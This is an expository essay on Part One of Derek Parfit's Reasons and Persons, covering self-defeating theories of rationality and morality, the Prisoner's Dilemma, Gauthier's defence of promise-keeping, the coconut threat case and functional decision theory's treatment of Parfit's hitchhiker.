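# Self-defeating theories of rationality and morality in Part One of Parfit's Reasons and Persons

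## How a theory can defeat itself

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is a work of moral philosophy in four parts, which cover self-defeating theories, rationality and time, personal identity, and future generations. In *Introduction to the Collection*, which opens a volume of essays on the book, Sauchelli calls it a contemporary classic, read by psychologists and economists as well as philosophers. Part One examines the objection that a theory about how people should act defeats itself, because those who follow it, or try to, do worse at what it recommends. This objection judges the theory by its own standard, so it needs no premises from a rival view. Parfit thinks that all the best-known theories are self-defeating in one way or another, and asks what follows. He answers that in some cases nothing follows, in others we must extend the theory, and in others we must revise or reject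 it.

### The theories and the aims they give

Part One discusses three theories. One is the Self-interest Theory, or S, which is a theory about rationality. Its central claim is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his or her life go, for that person, as well as possible. S implies that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves, and that it is irrational to do what we believe will be worse for us. In risky cases, the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit. If an act has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing me a benefit B and a one-in-ten chance of bringing me a loss of 2B, its expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B.

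S leaves open what makes a life go well, and here Parfit distinguishes three further theories, which he calls theories about self-interest. On the Hedonistic Theory, what is best for someone is what gives that person most happiness. The Desire-Fulfilment Theory substitutes whatever would best fulfil the person's desires throughout life. On the Objective List Theory some things are good or bad for people whatever they happen to want: knowledge and the development of one's abilities might be on the good side, being deceived or losing one's liberty on the bad. (The names invite confusion. One can accept S and be undecided among all three, and most of Parfit's arguments about S hold on any of them.)

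Consequentialism, or C, is a family of moral theories on which the one ultimate moral aim is that outcomes be as good as possible. The simplest member is utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the total of benefits minus burdens. Other versions may also count equality or treat deception and coercion as bad in themselves. Parfit calls C agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aims. The Self-interest Theory, or S, is agent-relative because it gives each person the aim that their own life go well.

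Common-Sense Morality, or M, is also agent-relative. It is the ordinary view that we have special obligations to our children, parents, friends, clients, fellow citizens and others related to us. These obligations take priority over helping strangers, though only up to a point. I ought not to save my child from a bruise when I could instead save a stranger's life.

Parfit also distinguishes between formal and substantive aims, and much of his later argument relies on this distinction. Every moral theory gives people the formal aim of acting morally, and every theory of rationality gives them the formal aim of acting rationally. Theories differ in their substantive aims, which are what people should try to achieve according to each theory. A theory made up of prohibitions also gives people a substantive aim. If it forbids five kinds of act, each person has the substantive aim of never acting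 in those five ways.

### When success does the damage

In Parfit's usage, someone successfully follows a theory by doing whichever available act best achieves the aims the theory gives them. A theory is *directly* self-defeating when successfully following it makes things worse in the theory's terms. It is *indirectly* self-defeating when trying to achieve its aims, or being disposed always to do so, has that effect. Each kind can be individual or collective. Direct individual self-defeat would mean that a person who successfully follows the theory is certain to achieve his or her own aims less well than by not following it. Direct collective self-defeat means that if all the members of a group successfully follow the theory, the aims of each are certain to be achieved less well than if none had.

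S cannot be directly self-defeating for a single person. Suppose that my acts over the years make my life go as well as it could. Then no other act would have been better for me at any point, so I was successfully following S each time I acted. It therefore cannot be certain that successfully following S will make my life worse.

A parallel argument covers C. If a group's acts together produce the best outcome, no member could have improved on it by acting differently, so every member has followed C. Parfit has to refine his definition to get this result, because of a coordination problem. Suppose you and I each choose among three acts. The outcome is best if one of us does (2) and the other does (3), second-best if we both do (2), third-best if we both do (1), and bad otherwise. If we both do (1), we have each followed C, since either of us would have made things worse by switching alone.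 If we both do (2), neither of us has followed C, since either could have done better by switching to (3), yet the outcome is better than if we had both done (1). Parfit calls C indeterminate here. His definition includes the word "certain" because following C does not ensure one of the best outcomes in such cases but does not rule them out either, since we would also have followed C if we had reached one.

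The proof for C assumes that everyone shares a ranking of outcomes with something at the top. Temkin (2016), in *On the Nature and Structure of Self‐Interest, Morality and Practical Reasoning*, argues that the proof may fail at this assumption and that, depending on the nature of the good, an agent-neutral structure may not protect a theory from serious self-defeat.

S can, however, defeat itself when several people follow it. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two people separately about a crime they committed together, and each must decide whether to confess without knowing what the other has done.

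| | Second prisoner confesses | Second prisoner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner confesses** | 10 years each | First goes free, second gets 12 years |
| **First prisoner stays silent** | First gets 12 years, second goes free | 2 years each |

If the second prisoner confesses, the first serves 10 years by confessing and 12 by staying silent. If the second stays silent, the first goes free by confessing and serves 2 years by staying silent. Confessing saves the first prisoner two years either way, and the same reasoning holds for the second. So both successfully follow S only if both confess, and they then serve 10 years each when they could have served 2. Neither has made a mistake, since each has done the best thing available for himself or herself, but together they have made things worse for both.

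Parfit gives three conditions for the simplest cases in which a theory defeats itself: the theory gives different people different aims, how well each person's aims are achieved depends partly on what others do, and no one's choice affects what the others choose. The last condition is hard to meet, because two people who will meet again can reward or punish each other, and then it is no longer clear that the selfish choice is better for either. Parfit therefore doubts that what game theorists call "Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas" are true dilemmas. He has similar doubts about much of the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, where each side could see what the other deployed and respond.

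When many people are involved, the condition is met automatically, because what one person does will hardly change what thousands of others do. Each commuter gets to work faster by car, but if all drive, each goes slower than if all took the bus. Each soldier is safer running away, but more die if all run than if none do. Many of these cases involve public goods, outcomes that benefit even people who did not help produce them. My contribution may add more to the total benefit than it costs me, but so little of the added benefit comes to me that I do better by keeping my money. So S is very often directly collectively self-defeating, though Parfit denies that this refutes a theory of individual rationality.

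### Kate and the disposition that S ranks highest

One version of indirect self-defeat is trivial. Suppose that I steal whenever I think I can get away with it, and that I keep getting caught. My attempts to do what is best for me have left me worse off than honesty would have. Parfit sets such cases aside because the fault lies in my incompetence. S is not so difficult to follow that we could blame the theory for my failure.

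Parfit is interested in cases where a person makes no such mistakes and still loses out. He calls people *never self-denying* if they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. He prefers this term to "self-interested" because such people need not be selfish and may act from love or curiosity most of the time. For some people, having this disposition is worse for them than having some other, even if they never choose the worse act.

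Kate is a writer who accepts the Hedonistic Theory. Her strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible, and because she cares so much, she finds her work rewarding. This desire also drives her to work so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a time. If she worked less hard, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier, so when she overworks, she does what she believes is worse for her. But she would stop overworking only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be even worse for her. Her desire therefore makes her life better on balance, despite the periods of depression.

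Someone who holds the Desire-Fulfilment Theory can object that Kate gets what she most wants by overworking, and so may not be acting against her interests. Parfit has another example for that reader. My car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and you are the only other driver. I promise you a large reward if you drive me home, payable when we arrive. But I am *transparent*, unable to deceive others about my intentions, and I am never self-denying. Once we were home, paying you would only make me worse off, so I know I would not pay. You can see this, and you drive off. I cannot solve the problem by deciding to keep my word, because I cannot decide to do what I know I shall not do. If I had been trustworthy, you would have driven me home.

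Parfit thinks something like this is true of most people during most of their lives. *Why Should I Be Moral?* (Hooker 1986), a doctoral thesis that Parfit supervised, calls it the Paradox of Self-interest: we are likely to have richer lives if we care about some other ends strongly enough to sometimes act against our own good. How common such people are is an empirical question, but the argument requires only one person like Kate.

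### Why S does not fail in its own terms

Kate's case seems to be a problem for S. If, as S claims, the supremely rational aim is that one's life go as well as possible, then the supremely rational desire must be the desire for exactly that, and the supremely rational disposition must be that of someone who is never self-denying, who never acts against that desire. But Kate would be worse off with this disposition.

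Parfit begins his defence of S by pointing out that it applies to all acts, including those by which people change themselves. We can change what we want by forming habits, changing jobs, moving house or having children. Kate therefore has most reason to keep the set of motives that is best for her among those causally possible for someone of her nature. She knows that losing her passion for her books would be worse for her, so it would be irrational to get rid of it.

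S can consistently imply both that being never self-denying is supremely rational and that Kate should avoid being so if she can, because formal aims differ from substantive ones. Calling a disposition supremely rational evaluates it but doesn't imply that she should acquire it. Under S, Kate's only substantive aim is that her life go as well as possible. Being rational could be part of that aim if it were one of the things that make her life go well, as it might be on some versions of the Objective List Theory. In her case it isn't, and being never self-denying would make her life worse.

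So if Kate became never self-denying and suffered for it, her suffering would not result from acting as S requires or from having a disposition that S requires. Parfit therefore concludes that S does not fail in its own terms.

A critic might next argue that believing S makes people worse off, because those who accept S may come to think self-denial irrational and so never practise it. Parfit replies that this depends on what these people can change. If they can change their disposition and keep their belief, S implies that they should, and their loss comes from failing to do so. Similarly, a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is not at fault if the patient stays and dies. If people could change their disposition only by coming to believe some other theory, S implies that they should try to believe that theory. The comparison with the doctor does not help with the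 awkward case of people who can change neither, since they have not refused any advice. Parfit leaves this case until he has discussed moral theories that face the same difficulty.

### Does S demand the impossible?

A different objection is that, even if all this is true, Kate cannot avoid acting irrationally. If she keeps her strong desire, she will sometimes overwork, which is irrational according to S. But it would also be irrational for her to rid herself of the desire. Parfit accepts this implication but denies that it counts against S. In *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?* (*Dialogue*, 1996), Joseph Mintoff argues that it does, and that each of Parfit's replies is inadequate.

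According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", no theory may demand what a person cannot do. Parfit's first reply concerns the meaning of "can". With the desires she has, Kate may be unable to stop writing on a particular evening. But she could have stopped if her desires had been different, and Parfit thinks the principle requires only this. If it required more, anyone who believes that our desires determine our acts would have to conclude that no one ever acts irrationally.

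This deals only with a single evening. Whatever her desires are, Kate cannot both keep the best motives and never act irrationally. Parfit relies on an example of what he calls rational irrationality, in which a man drugs himself into temporary madness so that a robber's threats will not work on him. He argues that, on any plausible theory, it would be irrational for the man not to take the drug, but once he has taken it he cannot help acting irrationally. So an acceptable theory can leave someone with no way to avoid acting irrationally.

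The drugged man's case is less like Kate's than Parfit's argument requires. He is out of his mind briefly, in an emergency, whereas Kate freely and knowingly overworks for as long as she goes on writing. One could accept unavoidable irrationality in his case and still think that something is wrong with a theory that makes it a regular part of a good life.

Even so, the objection probably fails. It assumes that a person must be able to satisfy all of a theory's verdicts together, but "ought implies can" is usually a claim about each verdict separately. In Parfit's sense of "can", Kate can satisfy each one, since she can keep her desire and she can stop work tonight. The stronger premise would also count against every plausible theory in the case of the robber, which is a good reason to doubt it. Even a convincing defence of that premise would show only that S violates a principle about what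 theories may demand, not that S defeats itself. Mintoff's objection does reveal a drawback of S, which is that someone in Kate's position can have the motives S recommends and still never live a life without acts that are irrational according to S.

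## When it is rational to make oneself act irrationally

In the desert case, I am stranded because you can see that I would not pay you, and I cannot decide to pay you while knowing that I won't. Parfit adds that I could make this decision only if I believed that, by the time we reached my home, I would no longer be never self-denying. If I would believe this only if it were true, then I need a change in my disposition to get home.

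S therefore implies that I should make myself trustworthy if I can, by becoming disposed to keep my promises even when this will be worse for me. S also implies that I would act irrationally each time I kept a promise that was worse for me to keep. These claims are consistent, as in Kate's case, but one might still reject S on the ground that no good theory of rationality could imply that people should make themselves act irrationally. Parfit thinks that every plausible theory implies this in some cases, and he argues for this with the case of a man who drugs himself to resist a robber.

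### The robber and the drug

A man breaks into my house and hears me calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He orders me to open the safe where I keep my gold, and says that unless he has it within five minutes he will start shooting my children, one by one. It would be irrational to give him the gold, because he may well then kill us all to stop us describing his car to the police. It would also be irrational to ignore him, since he may kill one child to prove that he is serious. Then I remember reading *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling, and I drink a drug that briefly makes me very irrational. I tell the man that I love my children, so he should please kill them. When he tortures me, I ask him to go on. Nothing he does can now make me open the safe, and since I am in no state to write down his car's number, he has less reason to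 kill me.

Parfit calls this case Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery and uses it against a principle he labels (G1). According to (G1), if it would be rational for someone to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive cannot be irrational. It was rational for me to drive myself mad, and it would be irrational to make myself sane while the man is still in my house. But what I do in that state is still irrational, so (G1) is false. Parfit calls my condition rational irrationality.

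The case is convincing against (G1), but a philosopher could give up (G1) and still hold the narrower view that promises are special. Someone who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage is not raving, and acts for a reason that most people respect.

### Can S support a belief that contradicts it?

In some agreements, each person promises to make a sacrifice provided that the others do the same. Everyone does better if all keep their promises than if none do, but each person does better still by breaking their own. If others know that I am never self-denying, meaning that I never do what I believe will be worse for me, they will leave me out. Some writers infer that it would be better for me to become trustworthy. Parfit points out that it might be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining never self-denying, and to break promises when I can do so secretly. To make the argument as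 strong as possible, he assumes that cheap lie detectors have made everyone transparent, so nobody can merely seem trustworthy.

Suppose also that we could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep our promises even when this will be worse for us. Call this belief B. S then implies that we should acquire B, perhaps by paying hypnotists, who would also have to make us forget hiring them, since we could not keep B if we remembered why we had it. Some people argue that if S implies that we should acquire B, B must be justified. They extend the argument to other acts that morality requires. If this argument worked, it would show that moral reasons are stronger than self-interested ones, and so solve what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the profoundest problem of Ethics".

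Parfit's first objection is a dilemma. S and B are incompatible, because according to S it is irrational to keep such promises. If S is true, B is false. If S is false, B might be true, but a false theory's recommendation is no evidence for B. So B is either false or unsupported. The argument is the same if we speak of the best theory instead of the true one.

This objection seems sound. S recommends believing B only because the belief would benefit us, and a belief can benefit us without being true. But Parfit knew people who were not convinced and thought that the recommendation might still count in B's favour even if S is false. In reply, he describes a case in which S recommends a belief that looks plainly mistaken.

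### Threats and the fatal coconut

Suppose I say that I will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if my doing X would be worse only for you, and a threat if it would be worse for both of us. *Threat-fulfillers* always carry out their threats, even when they know that doing so will be worse for them. In a world where everyone else is transparent and never self-denying, a threat-fulfiller would do very well, and could demand the largest share of any joint benefit by threatening not to cooperate, or enslave others by threatening to destroy everyone. Others could defend themselves by becoming *threat-ignorers*, who ignore all threats even when this will be worse for them. Threatening a transparent threat-ignorer would be pointless, because the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would then have to carry it out.

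In Parfit's case My Slavery, you and I share a desert island, and we are both transparent and never self-denying. You then become a threat-fulfiller, and you force me to work for you by regularly threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. Your only constraint is that you must leave my life worth living, or I would have no reason to give in. Killing you would not help, because the bomb goes off unless you regularly dial a secret number. But I can make myself a threat-ignorer, which we can suppose involves coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. There is a small risk that you will threaten me anyway, but the change will almost certainly free me, so S implies that I should make it, and I do.

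Then, for a moment, you forget that I have changed. You want a coconut I have just picked, and you threaten to blow us both up unless I hand it over. I act on my new belief and refuse, and you blow us both up.

Parfit thinks that my refusal is irrational, because I know that it will be disastrous for me and better for no one. Yet it was rational for me to acquire the belief I act on. The case is meant to refute (G2), the principle that if it is rational to make oneself believe that some act is rational, then the act is rational. Parfit also rejects (G3), the claim that a belief gains support if a false theory implies that we should make ourselves hold it. If a false theory implied that we should make ourselves believe that the Moon is blue, that would give us no evidence about the Moon. One can keep (G2) by insisting that it is rational to die for the coconut. The case does not show this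 to be contradictory, but few people will want to say it.

In an appendix, Parfit works out which dispositions would be best for each person if everyone were transparent. He starts from a situation he calls the Status Quo, in which no one is ever self-denying. A trustworthy person gains more as more other people become trustworthy, and these gains need not come at anyone's expense. A threat-fulfiller gains most when no one else ignores threats, and these gains make someone else worse off. Someone who merely ignores threats can never do better than in the Status Quo, and gains only by avoiding losses to threat-fulfillers.

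From the Status Quo, it would probably be better for each person to become a trustworthy, threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer. But once everyone ignores threats, making threats is useless, and a threat-fulfiller who makes one by mistake will have to carry it out. Because it may then be better to stop being a threat-fulfiller, Parfit concludes more firmly only that each person should become a trustworthy threat-ignorer. Everyone would gain if all became trustworthy, but everyone might lose if all became threat-fulfilling threat-ignorers, even though each had gained by making the change, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Parfit thinks this explains why morality requires us to be trustworthy but has no similar general requirement about threats.

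But the argument about rationality applies equally to promises and threats. S recommends ignoring threats for the same reason that it recommends being trustworthy. If this reasoning shows that it is rational to keep a promise when doing so is worse for oneself, it should also show that it is rational to refuse the coconut.

### Gauthier's defence of keeping one's word

David Gauthier is the main defender of the view that Parfit attacks. From 1975 onwards, he argued that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when doing so makes one worse off. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a farming story from Hume. My crops will be ready next week and yours a week later, and we would each do better by harvesting together. You will help me only if you believe that I will help you afterwards, and I am a poor liar. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped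 me, I will gain nothing by helping you. If it is rational to do only what will then be best for me, I know that I will not return your help. I therefore cannot sincerely assure you that I will, and I harvest alone.

Parfit's answer would be that I should make myself irrational in a useful way. Gauthier asks why we should call this irrational. A belief can be useful but false, because truth is a standard for beliefs that does not depend on how we reason. Gauthier denies that particular acts have any comparable standard. My concern is how well my life goes, and my way of deliberating affects this through both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, and count an act as rational if the best way of deliberating would select it. I then have reason to help you harvest,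 and I don't need to make myself irrational to do so.

Gauthier applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich and shrewd scholar will give you a million dollars if he believes, at midnight tonight, that you intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning that would make you miserably ill for a day. By morning you will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Gauthier thinks that you should drink. He argues that, if it were the only way to convince the donor, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, set to release the toxin at eight. Deciding to drink would get you the same money without the bad night.

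Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, replies that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. Gauthier calls the whole course rational because its outcome is better than that of never forming the intention. Levy argues that we should judge the act of drinking the toxin in the same way, by comparing it with not drinking, which is better. Gauthier would refuse to assess the act separately, but he then needs a reason to think that if a course of action is rational, each act in it is rational too. The benefits of deliberating in his way cannot be that reason, since Parfit and Levy can both accept that these benefits are real.

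### Three versions of Gauthier's view

Parfit replies to other statements of the view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, which he completed in 1994. He distinguishes three versions of the claim that it is rational to act on an advantageous disposition, and these have different implications about the coconut.

| | It is rational to act on a disposition if | The coconut | The coconut, if ignoring threats once saved my life | A promise that I could secretly break |
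|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(A)** | I acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would improve my life | Refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
| **(B)** | I now have reason to believe that acquiring it improved my life | May hand it over | Refuse | Keep it, if being trustworthy has paid overall |
| **(C)** | I have reason to believe that having it is improving my life now | May hand it over | May hand it over | Break it |

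Gauthier began with (A), and at first accepted that I should refuse you the coconut and die. He later moved to (B). Under (B), I need no longer follow my disposition once I learn that acquiring it was a mistake, as I do when you threaten to kill us both.

Parfit then changes the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer saved my life some time ago. A rescue party has now landed, and I shall soon be free if I give you the coconut. Since acquiring the disposition improved my life, (B) implies that I should still refuse. But it would now be rational for me to lose the disposition if I could, and Parfit sees no reason why it should still be rational to act on it. We may feel that someone who has gained from being trustworthy should remain so when it becomes a burden. It is much harder to feel that I should ignore your threat and die only because the disposition was once useful.

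Gauthier could avoid all this by adopting (C), but he would lose much of his case for keeping promises. He had argued that being trustworthy makes our lives go better on the whole. (C) requires that being trustworthy be in my interests when I have to keep my promise. Parfit thinks Gauthier shows, at most, that it is in my interests while I am negotiating. The two times sometimes overlap, because I may be making a new agreement while I keep an old one. But if I could break a promise quickly and in secret, it would be best for me to stop being trustworthy just long enough to do so, and (C) implies that I should.

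Gauthier might answer that a trustworthy person is unable to break the promise, and that it cannot be rational to do what one is unable to do. Parfit replies that I might also be unable to hand over the coconut, and this would not make it rational for me to cause my death.

(C) also has odd implications in the robbery case. Gauthier accepted that my mad behaviour was rational, and pointed out that it usefully convinced the robber that threats would not work. So Parfit supposes that the robber saw me take the drug and already knows its effects. While I wait for him to leave, I burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but (C) implies that it is rational, because it results from a disposition that is good for me to have at the time. The objection to (C) is very strong here, since if even this act is rational, it's hard to see what Gauthier means by "rational".

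### Assurances and threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier uses another test, which treats promises and threats differently. It is rational to honour an assurance if doing so leaves me better off than if I had never given it. Returning your help with the harvest passes this test because, although I do worse than if I cheated you, I do better than if I had worked alone.

Threats normally fail the test. Suppose we share the upkeep of a lane, and I would rather maintain it alone than let it decay. To stop you from leaving the work to me, I threaten to let the lane decay unless you do your part. If you still leave the work to me and I carry out my threat, I end up worse off than if I had never made it. Carrying it out would therefore be irrational. Since a rational person cannot sincerely intend to do what they know will be irrational, I cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier concedes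 that this undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

He then softens the contrast. If a firm gains overall from a policy of retaliating against rivals' price cuts, it is rational for the firm to retaliate even when it loses money in a particular case. But no rational person could sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would lose more if carried out than the whole policy had gained.

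The new test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose that I get 5 if we harvest separately. If we help each other, there is a 0.8 chance that I get 8 and a 0.2 chance that I get nothing, so my expected benefit is 6.4. It seems rational to promise you my help, but if I am unlucky, keeping the promise will leave me worse off than if I had not made it. The most I can sincerely promise is therefore to help you if I am lucky. You get 10 if I help you, nothing if I don't, and 9 if you work alone. Since I shall keep my promise only 80 per cent of the time, its expected benefit to you is 8, which is less than 9, so you turn it down. Gauthier's remedy is to make the promise part of a policy that is beneficial overall.

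Parfit's essay does not discuss this test, but his revised coconut case seems to count against it. If ignoring threats once saved my life, then even if I refuse the coconut, I do better than if I had never become a threat-ignorer, because I would then have died sooner. The test therefore appears to imply that I should refuse.

MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier's theories cannot justify keeping promises either. Once you have helped with my harvest, I no longer benefit from intending to help you. I would then benefit most from intending not to help, so by Gauthier's own standard I should adopt that intention. You can foresee this, so you do not help me in the first place. This is much the same difficulty that Parfit finds in (C). Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that someone whose commitments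 would lapse in this way does not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that nobody can have a better one while their desires stay the same, because they will still prefer whatever would then best satisfy those desires.

MacIntosh also charges Gauthier's 1994 theory with incoherence. If a sincere threat would protect me, the theory recommends that I cause myself to intend to carry it out, perhaps by having myself brainwashed. But MacIntosh thinks the theory also forbids this step, because it counts the resulting intention as irrational. This charge is weaker because, as Parfit argues about S, we can call an intention irrational and still think it rational to cause ourselves to have it.

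MacIntosh's own solution is that I should change my desires so that I care more about keeping my word than about my original goals. Keeping my promise would then be what I most want to do. This would make it rational on a theory that equates rationality with fulfilling one's present desires, but not on S if keeping the promise still makes my life go worse.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Decision theorists now discuss a version of the desert case that they call Parfit's hitchhiker. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) presents a version in which I am dying in the desert, and a driver will take me to the city only if I will pay her $1,000 when we get there. She can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for me as losing $1,000,000. Once I have reached the city, should I pay?

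Causal decision theory implies that I should do whatever will have the best effects. Evidential decision theory implies that I should do whatever would be the best news to learn I had done. Both imply that I should not pay the driver, because by then I would already be safe. But the driver can tell that I would not pay, so she leaves me in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory. On this theory, I should ask which result of my decision procedure would be best, given that an accurate predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. If the driver judges both kinds of people with 99 per cent accuracy, someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. Someone who would not pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. So I should pay, even though I am already in the city.

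Parfit could accept these figures, which show that it is better to be someone who would pay, and he agrees that it would be rational to become such a person. He would still call the payment irrational, because by then it costs me $1,000 and brings me nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had made that commitment. This is close to the inference Parfit rejects in the coconut case. They also expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. Parfit thinks we can hope for this but cannot assume it, since the best theory might imply that we should believe a different one.

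The two sides also disagree about threats. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who has started a program that will publish damaging information unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time. People who would pay always lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose $900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the victim should refuse, even after receiving the blackmail letter and knowing that the prediction was wrong and that refusing will cost $1,000,000. They list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of their theory, but their verdict is closer to the view about the coconut that Gauthier had given up.

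Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is also incomplete. To apply it, I have to consider what would follow if my decision procedure gave a result that it logically cannot give. They admit they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and call it the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

The verdict that I should pay may not depend on this part of the theory. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) study a related problem with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected me to take that box alone on seeing the money in it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that leaving the $1,000 behind is equivalent to paying the driver, and that I should do both. MacDermott and colleagues trace the verdict about the boxes to what they call updatelessness, which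 means choosing a rule for action without first taking into account what one has observed. Causal decision theory would give the same verdict if we changed it in this one respect.

If the two problems are equivalent, the argument for paying the driver requires me to ignore, when I choose, the fact that I am already in the city. The expected losses show what kind of person does better in the desert, which Parfit already accepts, but they do not show that I should ignore this fact when I choose.

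## Why consequentialism may tell people not to be pure do-gooders

Parfit's defence of S also applies, with a few changes, to consequentialism (C). He calls people *pure do-gooders* if they are disposed to always try to make the outcome as good as possible. He thinks that if we were all pure do-gooders, the outcome would be worse than if we had certain other motives. C would then be indirectly self-defeating for us as a group, though it might not be for any one of us.

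Parfit applies C to anything that can make outcomes better or worse, including our desires, our beliefs, the climate and the colour of our eyes. The best motives are therefore those that would make the outcome best if we had them. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee questions extending the theory beyond acts. But Parfit's argument depends little on this extension, because acquiring or getting rid of a motive is itself an act. Even a theory about acts alone implies that we should change our motives when this would make the outcome better.

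### How a world of pure do-gooders could go worse

On any plausible version of consequentialism, happiness is a large part of what makes outcomes good. Most of our happiness comes from acting on certain strong desires, such as love for particular people and the desire to work well. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on these desires, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole. Even if each of them always chose the best act available, together they might be much less happy than people with other motives.

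Pure do-gooders would also be prone to self-deception. If I want someone dead, I can easily persuade myself that the death would be for the best. Parfit concludes that it would be better if we were strongly disposed not to kill unless we believed that killing would make the outcome very much better. He makes similar but weaker claims about deception and coercion.

Self-deception causes harm by leading people to act mistakenly. Someone who kills because of a convenient false belief has usually not done the best act available. If everyone always judged correctly, the only remaining harm would be the loss of happiness.

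Parfit assumes that a world of pure do-gooders would go worse in these ways than a world in which we had the best motives possible for us. He allows that the world of pure do-gooders might still be better than the actual world. He thinks his assumption is probably true, and would rather discuss what follows from it than argue about the facts.

Parfit also doubts that most of us would become pure do-gooders even if we were convinced of C. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called act utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy" for this reason, and thought we should reject any theory whose believers would seldom do what it requires. Parfit replies that this is plausible if morality is something we invent, as Mackie believed. On other views, we can only hope that the best theory is less demanding. If we cannot become pure do-gooders, C again implies that we should try to have the best motives possible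 for us.

### What C implies for each person and for everyone

If our all being pure do-gooders would make the outcome worse, according to C it would be wrong to make ourselves pure do-gooders or to remain so. Parfit concludes that C does not fail in its own terms, because the bad effects come from a disposition that C implies we should avoid.

This argument has a gap, because something can be bad if everyone does it but good if only I do. Venkatesh, in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, borrows an example from Fred Feldman. A child falls through the ice in the middle of a pond while several adults are standing around the edge. One adult could save the child, but if two went out, they would all fall in. If I know that nobody else will go, I should go. Similarly, if most people will go on loving their families and pursuing their own projects, I may do the most good by becoming a pure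 do-gooder.

Parfit accepts this. Writing in January 1983, he could predict that most people would keep much the same motives, so C might require him to avoid close personal ties and become a pure do-gooder. His assumption therefore implies only that we should not all be pure do-gooders.

It may seem unfair that a few people should give up most sources of happiness because others do so little. Parfit therefore describes *Collective Consequentialism*, according to which each of us should have the motives that would be best if everyone had them. Under C, a rich person ought to give away almost all their income, since even the last tenth would do more good if the very poor spent it. Under the collective theory, they should give only what the best international income tax would take, which might be a half or a quarter. But some versions of this theory require us to ignore what other people will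 actually do, which could be disastrous.

Because C gives everyone the same aim, it cannot be directly self-defeating, but it can still leave us short of the best outcome, as in Parfit's coordination problem:

| | You do (1) | You do (2) | You do (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I do (1)** | Third-best | Bad | Bad |
| **I do (2)** | Bad | Second-best | Equal best |
| **I do (3)** | Bad | Equal best | Bad |

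If each of us expects the other to do (1), C gives neither of us a reason to switch first. One remedy is to apply C to groups as well as individuals, as Venkatesh does. As a group, the two of us ought to do (2) and (3).

### Clare and her child

Suppose that we all accept C and have the best motives. Since these are not the motives of a pure do-gooder, they will sometimes lead us to knowingly make the outcome worse, which is wrong according to C. In Parfit's example, Clare has one of the best possible sets of motives, which includes strong love for her child. She can give some benefit to her child or much greater benefits to an unfortunate stranger, and she chooses her child. Even if she counts parental care as good in itself, she still believes that she is making the outcome worse.

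Clare admits that her act is wrong, and that she could have acted differently if her motives had been different. But she denies that she is bad, because she acts from love, and it would be wrong for her to make herself lose that love. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing*. If her motives do not strictly determine what she does, he says instead that she is bad only in a very weak sense, because it is very hard for her to act otherwise.

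In another version of the case, Clare could save either her child or several strangers, and would save her child. It might then have been better if she had never loved her child. But she had no reason to expect such a choice, so it would have been wrong to try to lose her love beforehand. Once she faced the choice, she could not have stopped loving her child in time, because our deepest motives change slowly. It might be better if we stopped loving our children whenever more lives were at stake, but human beings cannot love in this way.

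Clare seems unable to avoid acting wrongly. If she keeps the best motives, she will sometimes make the outcome worse, and if she becomes a pure do-gooder, that change will itself make the outcome worse. C therefore seems to violate the principle that "ought" implies "can". Clare replies that this principle is most plausible when applied to blame, since it is hard to believe that someone would deserve blame and should feel remorse whatever they did. C does not imply this, because Clare can always avoid acts that deserve blame.

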